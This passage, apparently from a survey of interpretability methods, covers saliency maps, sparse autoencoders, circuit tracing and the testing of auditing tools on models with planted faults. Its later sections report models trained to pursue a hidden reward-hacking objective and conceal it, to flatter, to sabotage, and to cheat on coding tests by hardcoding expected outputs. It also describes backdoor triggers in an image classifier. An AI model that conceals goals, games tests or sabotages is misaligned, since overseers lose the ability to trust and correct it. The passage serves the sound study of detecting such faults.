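With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible for several more steps. The outline remained because these methods multiply the slopes by the picture itself. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0, so their attributions are 0 whatever the slopes are, and the digit shows up even if the slopes are random. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of relevance propagation equals gradient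 times input in some networks, so it has the same problem there.

An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps without using any model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a heat map may believe that the model relied on the bird when the outline comes only from the photograph.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so both it and the plain gradient passed the test. When a picture contains only one object, even a good method may highlight the same area for a trained and a random network. These results weaken the earlier verdict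 against guided backpropagation, but developers still have reason to run the test on their own task.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier designed so that people can see what each patch of a picture contributes. After the researchers randomised HiT's parameters, the ranking of the pixels in its maps had little in common with the original ranking, although the maps were more similar by a second measure. The researchers conclude that the model really uses the highlighted regions. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the parameters, because a method that turned the parameters into meaningless noise would also pass.

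### Cues that nobody suspects

The horse tag was found because someone examined pictures that contained it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help people who do not know what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, after adding a spurious cue (a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put a hospital's initials on the pictures of children who had not reached puberty.

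The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned the cue. They counted a model as relying on it if adding the cue to other pictures changed the answer to the chosen class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then showed pictures with the tag to both kinds of model and compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

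| Pictures and model | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal model | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal model | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model ignored it. For the dog pictures, the gradient marked the tag even more strongly when the model ignored it. A heat map that highlights a suspicious tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background. A heat map can only mark places, and some cues have no particular place. For example, Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray.

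The researchers compared the two kinds of model on ordinary pictures without the tag, to imitate a user who does not know about it. For hand X-rays, the similarity between their heat maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods tested, so the maps did differ. The researchers still conclude that the maps do not reveal the tag. These scores alone do not prove that, but it seems right, because someone checking a real model has no normal copy to compare it with, and a heat map cannot mark a tag that is not in the picture, just as the attribution to snow was 0 for a dog on grass.

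The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them, but not others, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a cue, where a low rating is the right response.

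| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations lowered people's ratings of the faulty models. However, the people who saw influential training examples also gave normal models a 3, so their lower rating did not come from telling the two apart. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty models. A concept score measures how strongly an answer depends on a property that the user has chosen and illustrated with examples, such as a tag, so the user has to think of the tag before the method can test for it.

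*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. However, its method also depends on comparing models that have learned a cue with models that have not. The comparison can show that explanations contain information about the cue, but not that a person with only one model could find it.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers that are small and old by current standards. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text classifiers, in which the best attribution method depended on the task and the kind of cue. Newer evidence from language models gives attribution some support. In Pando, a test on models with planted decision rules, gradient attribution improved investigators' results.

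Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attribution to check a specific suspicion about a visible cue. The developer should take inputs that contain the cue and compute the attribution for the answer that the cue accompanied in training. For the wolf classifier, this means explaining the answer "wolf" for pictures with snow. Because their results include many false alarms, the developer should also remove the snow and see whether the answer changes.

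## Reading features and circuits inside the network

A heat map could not show that the hip fracture model relied on a particular scanner, but a model that uses such a property must represent it somewhere in its activations. White-box methods look for it there, and some also change the activations to see how the model's answer changes.

### Why single neurons seemed hard to read

The simplest method is to pick one neuron, a single unit of the network, and look at the inputs that activate it most. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. If such a neuron is active when the network makes a mistake, a developer can't tell which of its meanings was involved.

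*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explored a possible cause. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has neurons because each property corresponds to a direction, meaning a combination of neurons, instead of a single neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three properties if "cat" has the direction (1, 0), "car" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "flute" has (−0.5, −0.87). Researchers can read a property by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the property's direction and adding the results.

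| What the picture shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Flute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three properties, so it looks polysemantic, but the scores still identify a single object correctly. The scores are weaker when two objects are present and cancel out when there are three. The arrangement therefore works only if the properties rarely occur together. That is true of most properties in text, since few sentences mention both a flute and a carburettor.

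### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to find the directions the hypothesis predicts. It rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of thousands. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract features from a single-layer language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes the same approach.

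1. **Collect activations.** The researchers run the model on a large amount of text and store the activations of one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each token (a word or part of a word) produces a list *x* of 4,096 numbers.
2. **Encode.** The SAE computes how strongly each feature is active: *f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ).
3. **Decode.** It adds up the directions *d*ᵢ of the active features to reconstruct the original list: *x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.
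4. **Adjust.** Training changes *w*, *b*, *c* and *d* to reduce

   ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features, so the SAE uses only a few at a time. The directions keep a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making them longer. If λ is 0.1, a feature with an activation of 3 adds 0.3 to the total, so using it helps only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.3. A property that is rare, or that changes the activations only slightly, may therefore never get a feature of its own. This is a problem when looking for weak points, because many of them involve rare situations.

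Training produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, researchers usually give a language model the passages that activate it most strongly and ask what they have in common. They can check the label by having another language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Labels can still be unreliable. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, one feature of Llama 3.1 8B has one label describing technical action words and procedure names, including identifiers in computer code, and another describing job titles and professional roles. A developer who read only the second label would overlook this feature when investigating a programming error.

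### What the features leave out

The reconstruction is never exact, and researchers can measure how much is lost by running the model with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually lowered a language model's text prediction to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This was a rough extrapolation in an online comment, and SAEs have improved since. But it shows that an apparently small reconstruction error can include much of what the model learned in training, and the cause of a failure may be in the part that the features do not cover.

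*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several other problems. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and a different random seed can produce different features from the same model. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes that information. Someone who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

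The test with random parameters from the previous section also applies to SAEs, which can produce features that look interpretable even when trained on networks with random parameters. Common overall quality scores do not reliably distinguish these features from ones that reflect something the model has learned. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence about how the model works.

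Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had faded by 2024 and 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams studying the same model produced different sets of features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. SAEs generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. Researchers can still use them to find possibilities that nobody had thought to test.

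### Competency Gaps

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) sort existing test results by the SAE features that are active in the tested model when it processes each question. They call each feature a concept. EvalTree instead groups questions by the abilities they require.

First, it calculates how strongly question *i* activates concept *c*:

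*s*(*c*, *i*) = sum of the concept's activations on all tokens / number of tokens.

Dividing by the number of tokens prevents long questions from dominating the results. However, a concept with an activation of 5 on a single token then scores 0.5 in a 10-token question but only 0.05 in a 100-token question, even if that token is essential to both.

The method then measures how well a benchmark covers the concept:

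coverage(*c*) = Σᵢ *s*(*c*, *i*) / average of this sum over all concepts.

A coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark, and a coverage near 0 means the benchmark hardly tests the concept. To find weaknesses in the model, the method calculates its average correctness, weighted by how strongly each question activates the concept:

score(*c*) = Σᵢ *m*(*i*) *s*(*c*, *i*) / Σᵢ *s*(*c*, *i*),

where *m*(*i*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a value in between if the benchmark gives partial credit. If three questions activate a concept by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the model gets the first wrong and the others right, its score is

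(0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.

Its plain accuracy is 67%, even though it fails the only question that has much to do with the concept. But the low weighted score depends almost entirely on that one answer. A standard formula for weighted averages, (Σ*s*)² / Σ*s*², shows that these three questions give about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted ones. A developer should check this number before treating a low score as a weakness.

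Finally, the method averages the results over several benchmarks, giving each the same weight regardless of its size. A concept's score can therefore be misleading if one benchmark has few questions about that concept. If a model scores 0.9 on a concept in a benchmark with 1,000 relevant questions and 0.1 in a benchmark with three, the average is 0.5.

Bohacek and colleagues formally call a concept a model gap only if its average score is almost zero, so the 0.2 in the example would not qualify. In the less strict procedure they recommend, users look for concepts with low scores, which a language model can then sort into themes. Because the calculation includes the questions the model answered correctly, it avoids wrongly attributing missed giraffes to trees. But if two concepts are active in the same questions, the scores can't show which one is responsible.

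### What the method found in Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. They used an SAE with more than 45,000 labelled concepts from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. A small number of concepts accounted for much of the coverage. The ten best-covered concepts included "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams" and a marker for the start of a new conversation or topic.

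The least-covered concepts often concerned the assistant's own role, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to play a character. Another 314 concepts (about 1% of the total), including some about law, were missing from all ten benchmarks. A high average on these benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of how Llama behaves when a user asks it to pretend to be a therapist.

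A benchmark can omit some concepts without being faulty. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need questions about Manchester United. A language model judged 4.9% to 34.5% of the Llama concepts to be relevant, depending on the benchmark. The developer therefore has to decide which omissions matter for the intended use.

Bohacek and colleagues report that the method found both new weaknesses in models and ones that earlier research had documented, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found the known weaknesses without anyone naming them in advance, which is encouraging but does not show how many of the new findings are real.

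The method adds little computation for a developer who is already running a benchmark, because it needs only one small extra calculation at a single layer. Its main limit is that it can only find gaps in concepts that the SAE contains. For example, if the SAE has no feature for sarcasm, the method can't detect that a benchmark lacks sarcastic questions or that the model fails on them. A larger or more representative SAE reduces this problem. For a model without its own SAE, the researchers show that one from another model can be used, although it then describes the questions using concepts learned from that other model.

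### Turning activations into text

SAE features need labels before anyone can use them. Several other methods produce text directly.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The activations of an intermediate layer | The words the model would predict if that layer were the last |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in ordinary language | An answer in ordinary language |
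| Natural-language autoencoder | Activations only | A description, and a reconstruction of the activations from that description |

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires no training. A language model ends with a step that turns the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer:

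*p* = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*)),

where *h* is the list of activations at that layer, norm rescales it as the model does at the end, *U* is the model's table for converting activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues used it on Llama 2 while the model translated French words into Chinese. In the middle layers, the most likely output was often the English word, and the Chinese word took over only near the end.

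The logit lens can help developers distinguish two kinds of mistake. If the right answer is likely in a middle layer but a wrong one replaces it later, the model had the relevant information and some later step overrode it. If the right answer never appears, the model may lack the information, or the logit lens may be unable to read it. Early layers often represent information in a form that the final step does not handle well. The tuned lens, which Barez and colleagues also describe, therefore uses a separately trained conversion for each layer.

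An activation oracle can answer more complicated questions. It is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input, along with a question such as "Is the user angry?" Its developers train it on questions whose answers they know, such as questions about the text that produced the activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model could also recover information that another model had learned through fine-tuning and that was not in the text.

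An oracle is a language model, so it can give a convincing answer based on the question alone, even when the activations contain nothing relevant. One check is to ask the same question with activations from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question rather than the activations. Like a concept score, an oracle covers only what the investigator thinks to ask about.

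A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question. One language model writes a description of activations, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the first learns to include the information the second needs. This works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate stage is text instead of a list of active features.

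A description can contain false statements and still produce an accurate reconstruction. For example, a text about a sick dog might produce the description "a worried owner asks a vet about a poodle", and the reconstruction may be good even though the text doesn't mention a poodle. A developer can check the claims by removing one at a time and repeating the reconstruction. If the reconstruction gets no worse without "poodle", the activations give little support for that detail. The next section covers tests on models with planted faults, which show how much these tools help investigators.

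### Changing a feature to see what it does

Reading an activation shows what information is present, but the model may not use it. Steering tests this by changing the activation while the model is running. The simplest version adds a direction *d* to the activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*.

Steering takes a prompt, a direction and a strength α, and produces a changed answer. A positive α strengthens a feature and a negative one weakens it. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge even in answers to unrelated questions. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) points out that this intervention tests for a causal relationship instead of just observing that the feature is active when the bridge comes up.

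Strong steering, though, can push activations far beyond their normal range, where the model may behave unusually. The bridge experiment shows that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not how much it contributes to ordinary answers. Weakening a feature to the level it has when the property is absent is usually a better test, because it keeps the activations closer to ones that occur naturally.

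*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of change to remove a spurious cue. The researchers trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it was right only about 62% of the time.

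The researchers then identified the SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. A person marked those that had nothing to do with the profession, such as features for pronouns and names, and the researchers set them to zero. Accuracy rose to about 88%. After they retrained the classifier without those features, it reached about 93%, roughly the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

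As with the horse tag, sorting the mistakes on an ordinary test set would not have exposed this cue, because every biography from the same source fitted the shortcut. The features did expose it, but the language model was tiny by current standards, with 70 million parameters, and gender is easy for a person to recognise in a list of features. A cue such as one scanner's noise pattern might not have had a clear label.

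### Tracing a circuit

A single feature can show that a model registers a person's name, but not how the name leads to the answer. Circuit tracing tries to find the steps in between. A prompt and one word of the model's answer go in, and a graph comes out that shows which features influenced each other and how much they contributed to that word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic explain the procedure in *Circuit Tracing* (2025):

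1. **Build a replacement.** The researchers train a network called a transcoder. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder reproduces the calculation that leads from a layer's input to its output, using a small number of active features.
2. **Run the prompt.** They record which features are active and add an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They also hold fixed the model's choices about which earlier words to use at each point.
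3. **Calculate the influences.** With these parts fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them.
4. **Prune the graph.** A program removes features and connections that contribute little to the chosen word. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
5. **Check the result.** The researchers weaken or strengthen features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

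For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the two-step explanation, because a model that had memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin would have no separate Texas step to change.

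The fifth step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Ameisen compares this work to biology because researchers turn off part of the model to see whether the model stops doing what they think that part does.

### Why a model invents answers about half-known names

Language models sometimes decline to answer questions about people they know nothing about, yet invent facts about others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. One group of features, labelled "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress it, so the model can answer.

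This can go wrong. For example, using invented numbers, suppose the "can't answer" feature starts at 3 and a "known name" feature reduces it by twice its own activation.

| Name in the question | "Known name" activation | "Can't answer" activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | 0.2 | 2.6 | The model says it doesn't know |
| Familiar name, but the fact is missing | 1.6 | 0 | The model invents an answer |
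| Famous person, fact is known | 2.0 | 0 | The model answers correctly |

The "can't answer" feature responds the same way in the second and third rows, because whether the model declines depends on how familiar the name is, not on whether the model knows the particular fact. For example, Claude named a sport for Michael Jordan but declined for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

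In one natural case, the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave the title of a famous paper he had not written. The graph indicated that his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model could not produce a correct title.

This explanation is more useful to a developer than a list of wrong answers because it predicts where more will occur. Invented answers should be most common for names that appear often in the training data with few facts attached, such as minor politicians or researchers whose papers are often cited. A developer can test that prediction without access to the model's internals by comparing its answers about famous, half-known and made-up names.

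The evidence comes from one model and a few prompts, and several generations of Claude have come out since. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are mostly successes. Circuit tracing can explain some failures, but nobody can yet rely on it to explain a given failure found in testing.

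### The dispute about single neurons

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both add a second network, with errors of its own, because researchers believed single neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had co-written *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

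Cammarata attributes most apparently mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its role to related cases during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

He also blames old network designs. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of them were. His preliminary estimate for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions,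 and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how the researcher treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if only the strong response counts, but might have three if the weak responses count as separate jobs.

The 90% estimate also can't be fairly compared with the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found interpretable in 2023. The earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, a different and much older model, and the blogger thezvi objects to the comparison in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with new tools and found about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons interpretable, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large increase,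 though some of it may come from a looser standard.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replace some of these judgements with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its specialised groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents describe neurons, and a judge model using a neuron's description could tell passages that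 activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

Both results are weaker than they first appear. A 2.9% rise in average error could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or a doubled error on a few rare inputs, where many weak points lie. Telling passages about Colorado from random text is also fairly easy. If the judge is wrong about 5% of random passages, and the neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

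The 2.9% figure also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their error from rising by more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed was still about 20 times as high. The post is unreviewed, so its figures need confirmation. If they are right, larger models have a smaller proportion of neurons to examine for each answer but many more in total.

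Nanda's second objection would apply even if every description were accurate. According to Hindustan Times, he doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, because its effect may depend on which other neurons are active. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, too many for anyone to check.

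This matters less to a developer who starts from a known failure, because they need to examine only the neurons active in that case. Readable neurons would make this easier and avoid the reconstruction errors of a sparse autoencoder. Nanda's objection still applies to a developer who wants assurance that no serious weakness remains.

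## Testing inspection methods on models with planted faults

A developer may find ten weaknesses in a model using heat maps, autoencoders and automated audits without knowing whether it has 12 or 1,000. Nobody has the full list for any real model, so nobody can calculate what share of it a method finds. Researchers get around this by training faults or habits, called planted behaviours, into a model on purpose. If they plant ten and a method reveals seven, its success rate is 70%. They often call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

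A typical test has four steps:

1. One group trains a fault into a model and checks that the model shows it.
2. Investigators who don't know the fault examine the model with a particular tool.
3. They say what they think the fault is, and the first group compares their answer with the truth.
4. Other investigators try the same model without the tool.

The difference between the two success rates measures what the tool adds. Without the fourth step, a tool could get credit for finding a fault that anyone would have noticed after a few minutes of chatting with the model.

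### Planted triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier. Each fault was a trigger that made the classifier give a particular wrong answer. For example, they pasted a smiley face into about one in every 3,000 training pictures and labelled those pictures "bullfrog".

| Kind of trigger | Example | Wrong answer | How often it worked |
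|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted in | Smiley face | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Texture applied to the whole picture | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Object that was already in the picture | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and a test set without smileys would not have revealed the first fault.

The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a pasted trigger, and compared each heat map with the trigger's true position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. The test was also generous, because a developer who already has pictures of the trigger has done much of the work of finding the fault.

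Feature synthesis starts from an answer, such as "bullfrog", and adjusts an artificial picture until the classifier gives that answer with high confidence. A person then looks at the result and tries to recognise the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods of this kind with 1,000 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for textures. People did best on average when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, but the difference was not statistically significant.

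Multiple choice also makes the task easier than real debugging, where nobody supplies a list that includes the right answer.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran this kind of test on a language model, as a game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes and to keep this objective secret. Four teams of people then investigated the model. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench*.

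Four attempts are too few to show which tools mattered. Some people are also better investigators than others, and the teams can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the people with an investigator agent, a language model given tools and told to find out what is wrong with another model. Researchers can run the same agent from scratch as many times as they like, with or without a given tool.

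The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its runs. It tended to settle on an early idea and stop looking for others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Repetition alone could explain a gain of that size, since four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴).

The most useful tools were a search of the model's training data and the interpretability tools. In one run, the agent found signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to it. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too high, and testing a single planted objective can't show which tools would work on others.

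### AuditBench

*AuditBench* presents a benchmark of 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models, all versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include constant flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and hid it in two ways, which gave four versions of each. In half of the models, they planted the behaviour using 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, such as accounts of fictional evaluations.

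Many of the models then described their behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers rewrote these admissions to remove the revealing parts and trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained a second version on the rewritten answers too, but also gave it the original admissions as examples of what not to write. The second version revealed less.

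The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if a judge model found the behaviour among them. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
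|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that somebody else began, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. In each, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all of the target's responses at once. One of these tools was especially good at finding the favouritism towards Anthropic. When the target had to write a user's message, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the four versions.

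The top score partly reflects how the researchers planted the faults. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Those models had learned from thousands of texts about their own behaviour, so they unsurprisingly produced similar text. The overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Models are seldom trained on 40,000 documents describing their natural weaknesses, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how well the method would find such weaknesses.

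The results of white-box tools also depended on how the researchers had made the target model. The table shows the average result for five such tools: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model to hide it | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
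| Conversations | Good examples only | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | 3.8 points lower |

The gains and losses roughly cancel out. Honesty steering lowered the average for the first group. It did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points better than chat. The most useful tools were activation oracles and the second kind of steering, which pushes the model towards how it responds when forced to begin a confession. The autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any group.

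In all these results, nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without lowering the score, so the success rates don't measure how many false alarms a developer would have to check. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result only one time in 32. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and hiding made a large difference in *AuditBench*.

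### Why useful evidence often failed to help

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could write the beginning of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. This is why the versions with automatically generated prompts did much better, although the underlying techniques were the same.

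Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false admissions. The Petri summaries also distracted it. Agents that read them questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The summaries helped with some behaviours. With them, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 without them. But it discovered a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

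The third difficulty is that recognising evidence for a known fault is much easier than thinking of the fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder's active features included some for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed to the right subject. The agent then asked the model general questions about puzzles and code, but never asked it to solve an impossible problem.

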